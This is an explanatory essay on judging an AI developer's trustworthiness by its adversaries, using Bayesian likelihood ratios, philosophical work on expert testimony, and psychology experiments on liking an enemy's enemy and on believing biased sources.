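# Inferring an AI developer's trustworthiness from who its adversaries are

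## What the inference claims and when it is sound

People who cannot see inside a company often judge it by its enemies. They reason that if dishonest or self-serving people attack it, the company must be doing something right. An adversary cue is a particular person's or group's opposition to a company, when someone uses it as evidence about the company's character. An ally cue is support or funding used the same way.

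Both cues come up in arguments about frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the evidence that would settle whether a lab deserves trust, such as unpublished test results and internal arguments over safety, stays inside the company, while its quarrels are public. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in 2026, people could count the quarrel in Anthropic's favour if they already distrusted the Pentagon, or against Anthropic if they trusted the Pentagon.

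The inference is much older than the industry. At the Democratic convention of 1884 Edward Bragg, a delegate from Wisconsin, seconded the nomination of Grover Cleveland, then governor of New York, and told the hall that the young men of his state loved Cleveland for the enemies he had made as well as for his character. The enemies Bragg had in mind were the men of Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York City, whose speakers were telling the same convention that Cleveland could not carry his own state. (He carried it that November by little more than a thousand votes.)

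Franklin Roosevelt (1932), in his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, made the inference about himself. He said that the propaganda of certain utility companies had attacked him for four years as "a dangerous man", and later told his listeners, "Judge me by the enemies I have made." In the next sentence he asked them to judge him by the "selfish purposes" of utility leaders who had sold the public watered stock, meaning shares with too little real investment behind them. Roosevelt saw that having enemies proves nothing by itself, and he supplied the missing premise by saying what kind of enemies they were.

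### The premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. X opposes company C.
2. X opposes what is good.
3. So C is good.

The second premise has two readings. If it means that X opposes everything good, the conclusion does not follow, because X may oppose bad things too. A smuggler's enemies, for example, include both customs officers and other smugglers. For the argument to be valid, the premise has to mean that X opposes only good things, which is true of hardly anyone. A company that fights every regulation fights the foolish ones along with the sensible ones.

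The strict version fails, so the inference needs a looser premise, that X attacks good companies more often than bad ones. If that is true, an attack from X makes it somewhat more likely that C is good. The premise is about X's habits, so disliking X is no evidence for it. Proof that X is a bad person is no evidence either, since bad people pick their targets for many reasons.

The conclusion also needs narrowing, because a company can be good at one thing and bad at another. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) points out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people already divide their trust this way. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, or trust a bank with her current account but not her life savings. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, O'Neill asks whether a person is competent in the relevant matter, honest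 and reliable. She says she has friends who are competent and honest but whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget.

Trustworthiness here means being competent, honest and reliable in a stated matter, even when that is against one's interests. It differs from being trusted, because people can misplace both trust and distrust. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor*, O'Neill recalls the professionals who handed billions to Bernard Madoff, the fraudulent fund manager, and the parents who risked measles for their children because they wrongly thought the vaccine more dangerous. It is also unclear whether a company can be trustworthy in the way a person can. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis on trust in business, ties the answer to reliance, arguing that those who offer their own reliability as a reason for others to depend on them take on an obligation, and that the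 trustworthy respond to it. This account fits frontier labs fairly well, since they publish commitments and invite people to rely on them.

The inference often becomes modest once it specifies what the developer is being trusted to do. For example, a lab's public quarrel with a large customer is some evidence about whether it would hold to a contract term when such a customer pressured it, but almost no evidence about whether it would publish a bad test result.

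### How far an attack should move belief

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives "some evidence" a size. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the attack = odds before the attack × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the attack if the company is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the company is untrustworthy. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the company is trustworthy, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

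Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be trustworthy as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. A senator then attacks it. If this senator attacks a trustworthy company with probability 0.6 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.5, the attack multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 1, and the observer's belief that the company is trustworthy rises from 50% to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, about 55%. If the senator still attacks trustworthy companies with probability 0.6 but untrustworthy ones with probability 0.1, the attack multiplies the odds by 6, and belief rises to 6 ÷ 7, about 86%.

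Both senators attack trustworthy companies equally often and differ only in how they treat untrustworthy ones, which the everyday form of the inference leaves out. Knowing that a senator attacks honest companies gives very little reason to trust his latest target unless one also knows that he leaves dishonest companies alone. An adversary who attacks nearly everyone has a ratio close to 1, however wicked the adversary may be.

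The table adds a fraud investigator, who mostly attacks untrustworthy companies, and shows what the observer should think if no attack comes. The figures are invented for illustration, and each row starts with a 50% belief that the company is trustworthy.

| Adversary | Attacks if trustworthy | Attacks if untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an attack | Belief after no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
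| Indiscriminate senator | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| Selective senator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |
| Fraud investigator | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 14% | 69% |

The last column can be used to test sincerity. Anyone who treats the selective senator's hostility as strong evidence that a company is trustworthy must also lower their estimate for companies the senator ignores, from 50% to 31% on these figures. Someone who isn't inclined to do so probably does not believe the 0.6 and 0.1 figures and favors the company because they enjoy the quarrel.

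The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting belief. An observer who gives the company only a 20% chance of being trustworthy has odds of 1 to 4. The selective senator's attack raises those odds to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance, while the indiscriminate senator's attack raises the chance only to 23%.

### Opponents who repeat one another

Companies usually have more than one adversary, and several disreputable adversaries seem like stronger evidence of trustworthiness than one. If three adversaries each carry a likelihood ratio of 6, multiplying the ratios gives 216, which raises belief that the company is trustworthy from 50% to over 99%. Three with a ratio of 1.2 raise it only to 63%. Multiplying is valid only if the adversaries' hostility is independent given whether the company is trustworthy.

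In *Experts*, an article on how a layperson should choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) works out what happens when sources are not independent. His examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour passed from person to person. Applied to adversaries X and Y, his formula for the joint likelihood ratio multiplies two factors. The first is the likelihood ratio for X's attack alone. The second is the probability that Y joins in, given that X has attacked and the company is trustworthy, divided by the corresponding probability for an untrustworthy company. If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and Y's attack adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X eight times in ten whether or not the company is trustworthy, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1.

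Three opponents who merely repeat one another count as one piece of evidence. If the leader is six times as likely to attack a trustworthy company as an untrustworthy one, the attack raises belief that the company is trustworthy from 50% to 86%, and belief stays there however many others repeat it. An official whose department has taken up a minister's grievance, or a commentator who passes on another commentator's complaint, adds to the evidence only if they are more likely to join in when the company is trustworthy. If a follower would join the leader's attack with probability 0.8 on a trustworthy company and 0.4 on an untrustworthy one, the follower contributes a factor of 2, the joint ratio is 12, and belief rises to 92%.

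In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and contends that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra holds if Y would follow X equally often whether X is right or wrong, but how many real followers behave like that is open to dispute. If someone chose carefully whom to follow, and would have dropped a leader who kept picking the wrong fights, their position reflects some judgement of their own. For partisans who inherit their quarrels along with their party, Goldman's assumption seems close to the truth.

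A related error is to update on only one adversary. A large company has adversaries of every kind, including competitors, activists, legislators of both parties and former employees. An observer who picks out the one he despises and ignores the rest can reach any conclusion he likes. A correct Bayesian update includes all of them, and the respectable critics usually shift the estimate in the opposite direction.

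### Why adversaries attack

Estimating the likelihood ratio involves a good deal of guesswork about why people oppose a company. They may object to something it did, but they may also compete with it for customers, support a different political party from its founders or donors, or be negotiating with it and expect public pressure to improve the terms.

Of these reasons, only the company's conduct bears directly on its trustworthiness, and companies are attacked for cheating as well as for refusing to cheat. Competitors attack whichever company is winning, so a rival's hostility is modest evidence that the company makes a good product and hardly any evidence that its executives tell the truth. Partisan attacks track donations and friendships. An attack made as a bargaining tactic shows that the company has refused something, but what that implies about its trustworthiness depends on whether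 it refused over a principle or over price.

These reasons are alternative explanations for the same event, so learning that one is true weakens the evidence for the others. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, gives an example with two dice. A person who sees one die learns nothing about the other unless they also know the sum. If the sum is 7 and the first die shows 6, the second must show 1.

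Suppose that only two things could provoke an attack on an AI company: the company refused to do something improper, or it competes with the attacker. Each has a probability of one half, independently of the other, and either is enough to provoke an attack. Of the four equally likely combinations, the attack rules out the one in which neither reason holds. The company refused something improper in two of the remaining three, so an observer's belief in the refusal rises from 50% to 67%. If the observer then learns that the attacker is a competitor, only two combinations remain, competition alone and competition with a refusal, and belief in the refusal falls back to 50%. The attack is then no longer evidence in the company's favor, even though the observer has learned nothing bad about the company.

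Rivalry might explain a few hostile remarks but not a campaign that costs the rival a fortune, in which case the developer's conduct remains a possible explanation. A competitor may also search harder than anyone else for real faults, and find some. Even an honest speaker can have source bias, a motive to favour one side, and a biased charge still needs checking.

Roosevelt's quarrel with the utilities shows that opposition with an obvious motive supports only a narrow inference. He proposed to regulate holding companies and to base electricity rates on the money that investors had actually put in. Utility leaders who profited from the existing rules would have fought any candidate with that programme, honest or not. Their enmity was decent evidence that he meant to do what he said about rates, but almost no evidence of whether he would govern competently or tell the truth on other subjects.

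### Feuds that a company can choose

Some quarrels are better evidence than others because someone gave something up to pursue them. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of why this matters, using the example of job applicants whose education employers can see but whose ability they cannot. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1, and that getting a certain amount of education takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in wages for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able one. If employers pay 2 to anyone with that much education and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gains by studying (2 − 0.75 is more than 1) and the less able worker does not (2 − 1.5 is less than 1). Employers can then use education to tell the two apart, even if it teaches them nothing.

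A costly signal is an act that shows a quality because those without the quality would lose too much by imitating it. The net loss must be greater for those who lack the quality, so a large loss alone is not enough. A company that gives up a large contract to keep a published rule may be sending such a signal. A sincere company and a cynical one would lose the same revenue, but the sincere company's net loss is smaller because it cares about the rule or expects to benefit from its reputation for decades. If customers and recruits reward the decision enough to make up for the lost contract, a cynical company will make the same choice.

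For that reason, the cue weakens when a company can choose its feuds. Picking a fight with an unpopular figure may do the company no harm and bring it good publicity. The selective senator, for example, attacks trustworthy companies with probability 0.6 and untrustworthy ones with probability 0.1. If half of the untrustworthy companies he would have left alone learn to provoke him, while the trustworthy ones carry on as before, the 0.1 becomes 0.55 and the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.1. The probability that a company he attacks is trustworthy then drops from 86% to 52%, even though the senator himself has not changed.

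APM Reports' *FDR Reelection Campaign Speech* (2014) recounts how Roosevelt, campaigning for re-election in 1936, attacked the moneyed elite at Madison Square Garden and said he welcomed their hatred. The hatred may have been real, but a candidate who gains votes from having such enemies has a reason to provoke them that has nothing to do with how he will govern. In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill says that the untrustworthy have to mask their untrustworthiness, because claims that anyone can see through fail. Once the public starts to reward a company for its enemies, an untrustworthy company can use them to help hide its untrustworthiness.

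The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on who started the quarrel and who was harmed by it. An attack is better evidence of a company's trustworthiness if the company tried to avoid it and lost business it could not easily replace than if the company announced it in a press release.

### When one cannot judge the substance

Goldman's article contains the best case for judging a company by its adversaries instead of by what it did. Goldman argues, against the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's reliance on an expert need not be blind, because a novice who cannot follow the experts' subject still has five kinds of evidence about the experts: how they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. Most people are in roughly this position with a frontier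 lab. They cannot evaluate a test of a model's ability to help make a weapon, but they can find out who is paying whom.

To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. If a novice has excellent evidence that one of two rival experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice is justified in trusting the other expert more. This supports discounting what a biased adversary says about a company, but not thinking better of the company because that adversary dislikes it.

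Critics of the inference concentrate on that step. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from. A charge of negligence against a lab is true or false whatever the accuser's motives are. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2007 essay, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". He argued that reversing a foolish opponent's views doesn't make them a good guide, just as a car with a broken engine doesn't drive backwards at high speed. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a later discussion thread on the essay, mocked bloggers who write that "whenever the hated enemy attacks my ideas, I know I'm doing something right". The reader added that the internet has plenty of stupidity and that a badly punctuated death threat is nothing to be proud of.

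*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky, illustrates the scope of the objection with two imaginary Mormon archaeologists. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, which Mormons already have religious reasons to believe. The other claims that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines, which nobody has religious reasons to believe, so the second claim deserves more attention. If many Mormons turned out to hold the Zulu theory on religious grounds, it would no longer deserve that extra attention. Learning of a bad motive can cancel the support a claim seemed to have, but it cannot make the claim less probable than it was before anyone spoke.

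The same limit applies to companies. Suppose a politician accuses a lab of dishonesty, and an observer's trust in the lab falls from 50% to 35%. The observer then learns that the politician accuses every company whose founders gave money to the other party. That should return trust to 50%. Trust should rise further, say to 60%, only if the politician attacks trustworthy companies more often than untrustworthy ones. Such people may exist. One commenter on the reply points out that a pathological liar's statements can tend to be the opposite of the truth, and that the rules of probability allow treating them as evidence for the contrary. Yudkowsky allows the same exception in the passage that the reply quotes, where he says that flying-saucer cults would be evidence against aliens only if aliens suppressed such cults. Both sides therefore accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often real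 adversaries are reliably wrong. For most public figures, attacks probably have little to do with the target's honesty. Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds that people prefer patterns of liking where an enemy's enemy is a friend, suggests why raising trust to 60% feels natural anyway.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that indirect evidence adds little once better evidence arrives. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* he supposes that a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and that a pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability that the pavement is slippery at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Similarly, he argues, a listener who can follow a full technical argument learns very little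 more from the credentials of the person who made it.

An adversary cue comes at the end of a similar chain. A company's character shapes its conduct, and its conduct provokes, or fails to provoke, the adversary. Someone who has read the disputed contract and knows what the company did under it learns little from the adversary's reaction. Likewise, listeners in Roosevelt's Portland audience had no need to ask who his enemies were if they could weigh the substance of his speech. Most of the speech was about that substance: the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the main utility companies were overcapitalised by $520 million, the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire, and eight numbered proposals for regulation.

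Few people are in that position. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, granting that nobody can do without authority entirely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence that an argument leaves out. One commenter objects that only a few fields offer full technical cases to an audience able to follow them. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky exempts global warming from his own advice, arguing that so many observations bear on it that a layperson will do worse by trying to check them than by trying to decide whom to believe. Judging a frontier lab seems more like judging global warming than checking a proof in geometry. Outsiders can see only part of a lab's conduct, so what they see doesn't fully screen off the evidence from who its adversaries are. How much that evidence is still worth depends on what the adversaries know. A former employee or an inspector with access to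 documents may be reacting to conduct that outsiders have never seen, whereas a politician who has read the same newspapers as everyone else is not.

The most promising source for the likelihood ratio is the adversary's track record, the kind of evidence Goldman prefers. His example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. People without training can't check it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day, and a forecaster who keeps passing such tests gives them good reason to believe the next forecast. Accusations against companies sometimes become checkable in the same way, when a trial or a bankruptcy exposes a company's records. Suppose such records show that, of twenty companies, ten were trustworthy and ten were not. An adversary who had attacked six of the trustworthy companies and five of the untrustworthy ones has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An adversary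 who had attacked six of the trustworthy companies and only one of the untrustworthy ones has a ratio of 6. Someone who remembers only the attacks on trustworthy companies will count six in both cases and cannot tell the two adversaries apart.

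## Experiments on liking an enemy's enemy and believing a biased source

Likelihood ratios describe how an adversary's attack should change an observer's opinion of a company. Psychologists have studied how such information actually changes opinions since the middle of the twentieth century. Some experiments tested whether people come to like a stranger who has quarrelled with someone they resent. Others varied what an audience knew about a speaker's motives and measured how much the audience believed the speaker. None of these experiments concerned AI companies, and the older ones relied mostly on American students.

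### Heider's rule of signs

The psychologist Fritz Heider held that people are uneasy when their likes and dislikes do not fit together. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later gave his theory a mathematical form. With an observer, a senator and a company, for example, there are three relations: the observer's feeling about the senator, the senator's attitude to the company, and the observer's feeling about the company. Each relation gets a plus sign if it is favourable and a minus sign if it is hostile. The pattern is balanced if the product of the three signs is positive. If the product is negative, the observer feels some pressure to change one of the relations.

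| Observer's feeling about the senator | Senator's attitude to the company | Feeling about the company that gives balance |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (+) | Supports (+) | Likes (+) |
| Likes (+) | Attacks (−) | Dislikes (−) |
| Dislikes (−) | Supports (+) | Dislikes (−) |
| Dislikes (−) | Attacks (−) | Likes (+) |

The bottom row shows the adversary cue in its popular form. Two minus signs make a plus, so an observer who dislikes the senator is most comfortable liking the company he attacks.

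The signs show only whom the observer likes or dislikes. Someone who dislikes two senators gives both a minus, even if one attacks nearly every company and the other attacks only honest ones. An attack by the second senator is much stronger evidence that a company is honest. Anyone who follows the rule therefore uses their feelings about the senator in place of the likelihood ratio.

The rule is also too strict about three mutual enemies, whose signs multiply to a minus. Many people dislike both sides in a lawsuit and aren't bothered by it. Heider accepted that two hostile relations could go with a third, though he thought people preferred the third to be friendly. The rule doesn't predict which relation will change, either. Someone who dislikes a company and hears that a senator they hate has attacked it may come to like the company more or dislike the senator less.

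### Aronson and Cope's overheard supervisor

People can have sensible reasons to like an enemy's enemy. He may dislike the enemy for the same faults they do, which suggests shared values, or he may be taking their side on purpose, or he may make a useful ally. Aronson and Cope (1968), in *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, asked whether people would still like him without any of these reasons. They imagined a guest who is insulted at a cocktail party and two weeks later sees a police officer giving the offender a traffic summons. They guessed that the guest would feel fond of the officer, even though the officer knows nothing about the insult.

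To test this, they recruited 40 men and 40 women from introductory psychology classes at the University of Texas, supposedly for a study of creativity. Each student wrote three short stories about pictures. The experimenter read them and told every student that the stories were uncreative, varying only his manner. With half the students, chosen at random, he grunted and sighed as he read and then delivered the verdict as if he enjoyed it. With the others, he was gentle and told them not to worry too much about a single test.

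A supervisor then knocked, and the experimenter introduced him to the student. The two men stepped into the corridor, where the student could hear them through an air vent in the door. For half the students in each group, the supervisor praised a report the experimenter had written and promised to ask for a pay rise for him. For the other half, he called the report "virtually worthless" and threatened to have the experimenter replaced.

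Afterwards the department's secretary told the student that the supervisor badly needed people to telephone local residents and recruit them for another project. She said that other students had volunteered to make between 2 and 50 calls. Aronson and Cope measured liking for the supervisor by the number of calls the student offered to make. The supervisor did not know how the experimenter had treated the student, the experimenter did not know what the supervisor was about to say, and the secretary knew neither.

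| Average number of calls offered | Supervisor berated the experimenter | Supervisor praised the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter had been harsh to the student | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Experimenter had been gentle | 6.3 | 13.5 |

Students whom the experimenter had treated harshly offered to make about twice as many calls for a supervisor who berated him as for one who praised him. Students he had treated gently offered to make more calls for the supervisor who praised him.

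The supervisor was complaining about sloppy references in a report the student had never seen, so his reasons had nothing to do with the student. His rank made it unlikely that the two would ever discuss the experimenter. The students had no evidence that he shared their values. If anything, he resembled the harsh experimenter, since he told a subordinate that his work was stupid.

Aronson and Cope considered a rival explanation, that the supervisor's criticism made the experimenter look incompetent and so made his verdict on the stories hurt less. They thought it unlikely, because the gentle experimenter had also called the stories uncreative. If students liked whoever undermined that verdict, they should have favoured the harsh supervisor in both rows of the table, but after gentle treatment they did the opposite. Another explanation is harder to rule out. Students who had just met an unpleasant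 man may have assumed he was bad at his job too, found the supervisor's criticism accurate, and liked the supervisor for being a good judge of people.

Each group had only twenty students, and the number of calls varied widely from one student to the next. The error term in the published analysis implies a standard deviation of nearly ten calls, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between 12.1 and 6.2 of just below zero to about 12. Aronson and Cope report the difference as significant at the 5% level, but on these figures it is significant in a one-sided test and not quite in a two-sided one. The evidence for the crossover pattern as a whole is stronger. If the treatments had no such combined effect, chance would produce a pattern that strong less than once in 200 experiments. No direct replication seems to have followed.

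The experiment also lacked a neutral condition, in which the supervisor neither praised nor berated anyone. The students may have warmed to the man who berated their tormentor, cooled towards the man who praised him, or both. Both happened if a neutral supervisor would have attracted 9 or 10 calls, the average across all four groups, but the experiment didn't test this. The gap matters for the adversary cue because only a comparison with a neutral condition could show whether a shared enemy raises liking above its starting point.

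The students were also judging the person who made the attack, whereas someone who uses an adversary cue is judging its target. Heider's signs are the same in both directions, but a supervisor who berates an unpleasant man has done something a student might enjoy, while a company attacked by an unpleasant senator may have done nothing. Aronson and Cope report one result about targets in a footnote. When they asked students how much they had enjoyed working with the experimenter, the men tended to prefer him if the supervisor had praised him, and the women if the supervisor had berated him, however he had treated them. Aronson and Cope suggest that the women may have been more nurturing or less impressed by success. They had not predicted the result, so it is only weak evidence that people sometimes side with the target of an attack out of sympathy, whoever the attacker is.

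### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Other experiments tested when people believe a speaker, rather than when they like one. In one of the best known, published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an argument by either a criminal or a prosecutor for giving the justice system either more power or less. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but had little success when he argued for weaker enforcement, since readers expected a criminal to want that.

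Likelihood ratios explain why this is reasonable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's competitor criticises its honesty 90% of the time if the lab is honest and 99% of the time if it is not, and otherwise praises it. Criticism then has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, and lowers an observer's belief that the lab is honest from 50% to 48%. Praise has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10, and raises that belief from 50% to 91%. A habitual opponent's rare praise is therefore much stronger evidence than its usual attacks, and an observer can use it without liking or disliking the opponent. The calculation fails if the competitor has a hidden reason to praise the lab. For example, it might commend a lab's safety policy because it hopes a legislature will impose the same policy on smaller rivals.

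Later studies mostly supported the finding by Walster and her colleagues. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts, lists nine studies, including theirs, that fit the same pattern. Audiences generally found speakers who went against expectations more persuasive, and rated them as more honest, expert and impartial, than those who did what was expected. Wood also notes that the effect did not always appear. Few of the researchers had checked what their audiences expected the speaker to say, so some of the failures may have occurred because the speaker did not surprise the audience.

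In one of the exceptions, Koeske and Crano (1968) compared a speaker who took the expected side with a control speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. The predictable speaker was slightly less credible but just as persuasive. Audiences may therefore discount an obviously biased speaker less than one would guess from studies that, like Aronson and Cope's, compare a predictable speaker only with a surprising one.

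Wood also saw the effect as limited because it depends on listeners concluding that only the facts could have made a speaker take such an unlikely position. If the position is far from what listeners already believe, they may prefer another explanation. For example, someone convinced that a lab is dishonest might hear a long-standing critic praise it and conclude that the lab had paid the critic to do so.

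### Bias without dishonesty

People may discount a speaker for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Alice Eagly, Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated them in a 1978 experiment, which Wood describes in her thesis. Their subjects read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal immediately and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers described the problem so that readers started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment.

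The speech always took the same side, but some readers learned that the lawyer had previously been associated with either environmental interests or industry. A background in environmental causes led them to expect a knowledge bias, meaning that his knowledge of the problem would be one-sided. Others learned that his audience was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. When he spoke to environmentalists, readers expected a reporting bias, meaning that he would be unwilling to say what he really thought.

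Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive when the lawyer argued as readers expected, but they affected his reputation differently. Readers thought the lawyer with an environmental background was sincere but had a skewed view of the facts, while they thought the lawyer who pleased his audience was insincere. In both cases the speech was more persuasive when it went against the expected pressure, as when a lawyer with an industrial background argued for cleaning up the river.

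The same distinction applies to disputes about AI. A researcher who has spent ten years among people worried about dangerous models may sincerely overestimate a lab's failings, which is a knowledge bias. An executive who tells legislators whatever they seem to want to hear has a reporting bias. Proof that the researcher is sincere would rule out a reporting bias but not a knowledge bias.

In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) distinguish bias, which they define as skewed perception, from untrustworthiness, which they define as dishonesty, and suggest that some earlier researchers had conflated the two. Two experiments showed that people can tell the difference. In three further studies, seeing a source as biased reduced its credibility and persuasiveness, beyond any effect of seeming dishonest, inexpert or unlikeable. Their companion paper,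 *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*, applies this distinction to marketing. Shoppers who suspect an ulterior motive might think the seller is lying, or might think the seller honestly sees only the product's good side. Earlier studies of consumer scepticism had tended to overlook the second possibility.

Experiments on used cars help to show why the distinction is useful. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to estimate a car's value after hearing from someone who had examined it. They varied that person's mechanical expertise separately from his bias, describing him as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. If the seller's friends typically value cars $500 too high, a buyer who hears $6,000 from one of them can subtract the $500 and still learn a good deal about the car. If the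 friend is a liar whose figure has no connection with the car, the buyer can't correct the figure or learn anything about the car from it.

Biased adversaries of a company can be useful in the same way. A competitor may exaggerate every fault it finds, but its complaints can still be stronger when the faults are worse. The favourable drug-company studies that Goldman cites could have come from researchers who believed everything they wrote. A sensible reader corrects for the bias in such sources. Treating a biased source as a liar discards information, and believing the reverse of what it claims would be like valuing the car below its true price because the seller's friend praised it.

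*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but their scepticism faded as they tended to separate the content from its source. Similarly, people who dismissed an accusation against a company because of who made it could half-believe it some weeks later, when they remember the charge but have forgotten the accuser. If so, an adversary's bad reputation protects a company for less time than one might expect.

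### Judging a proposal by an opponent's reaction

In the experiments on bias, the audience had no particular quarrel with the speaker, but research on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and on American elections involves real opponents. One common reaction among them is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran three studies on whether people judge a peace proposal by its supposed source. In one, Israeli Jews read an actual peace plan written by Israelis and rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to the Israeli government. Another study used a Palestinian plan, and both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated it lower when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish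 hawks, like Arab respondents, thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not. The remaining study looked at how readers interpreted the terms, since people who distrust an author may read a worse meaning into the same clause.

Devaluing an opponent's proposal is sometimes reasonable. In a negotiation where one side's gain is often the other's loss, an opponent's support for a deal is some evidence that the deal favours the opponent. Voters used the same reasoning in California's 1988 insurance vote, when they learned from an opponent's position. This reasoning is less useful for judging a company's honesty, because a company can be honest without taking anything from its adversaries.

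These studies show that people think less of what an enemy supports. The adversary cue requires the reverse, that people think more of what an enemy rejects. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006) comes closest to testing this. Israeli Jews who read a news report that the Palestinians had rejected a concession offered by Israel rated the concession more highly than those who read that the Palestinians had accepted the same terms.

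Maoz found the effect among doves but not among hawks. This fits poorly with balance theory, because if dislike of the Palestinians drove the ratings, hawks would be expected to show the effect at least as strongly. Perhaps hawks opposed any concession and had no opinion left to change, while doves, who were open to a deal, inferred from the Palestinian response whether Israel had offered too much. The published comparison is between rejection and acceptance, so, as with Aronson and Cope's students, one cannot tell whether the enemy's rejection raised the rating or the enemy's acceptance lowered it.

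People may sometimes favor something because it hurts an opponent. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a negotiated settlement. The terms stayed the same, but approval depended strongly on whether the survey presented the settlement as a negotiating defeat for Israel. Assouline and Trager argue that people who feel an adversary has humiliated them respond to signs that the balance has been restored. Someone can enjoy an enemy's defeat without forming any belief about the victor, so a person who cheers when an AI company defies a minister they detest may have no view on whether the company tells the truth about its models.

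Stephen Nicholson ran survey experiments during the 2008 US presidential campaign, which he describes in *Polarizing Cues* (2014), a summary on the website of the *American Journal of Political Science*. He asked people about immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures, two issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain took the same position. One group, chosen at random, read only a description of the policy. Another also learned that Obama supported it, and a third learned that McCain did. Nicholson compared members of each party who had seen a candidate's name with members of the same party who had not.

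Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy when McCain backed it, and Republicans did the same when Obama backed it. Support from their own party's candidate did not make either group more favorable to a policy. In the full article, also called *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) reports the same pattern for George W. Bush, whose endorsement made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy but did not increase Republicans' support for it.

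Nicholson's control group shows that an opponent's endorsement lowered support below its starting point, which a comparison between two labels could not show. He also found that party labels did not polarise opinion in the way that politicians' names did, which points towards dislike of particular people. A Democrat who hears that McCain favours a foreclosure plan might instead infer that the plan is more conservative than it sounds, but a party's name ought to support much the same inference. However, a candidate's name also tells voters more than a party label does, so inference could still explain some of the difference. If the result carries over to companies, an attack from a famous individual may affect public opinion more than the same attack from an agency or a trade association. Nicholson tested only what happens when an opponent supports something, so his results cannot show that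 an opponent's attack raises support.

His finding that leaders failed to persuade their own side is not the general rule. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* starts from evidence that parties can move their supporters' views considerably by endorsing a policy. In three survey experiments, Robison found that supporters followed the party's endorsement much less if they also read that lobbyists or campaign donors had brought it about. Those supporters were treating an ally cue much as Bayes' rule requires, because an endorsement explained by money is weaker evidence that the policy is good.

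### From laboratory liking to opinions of companies

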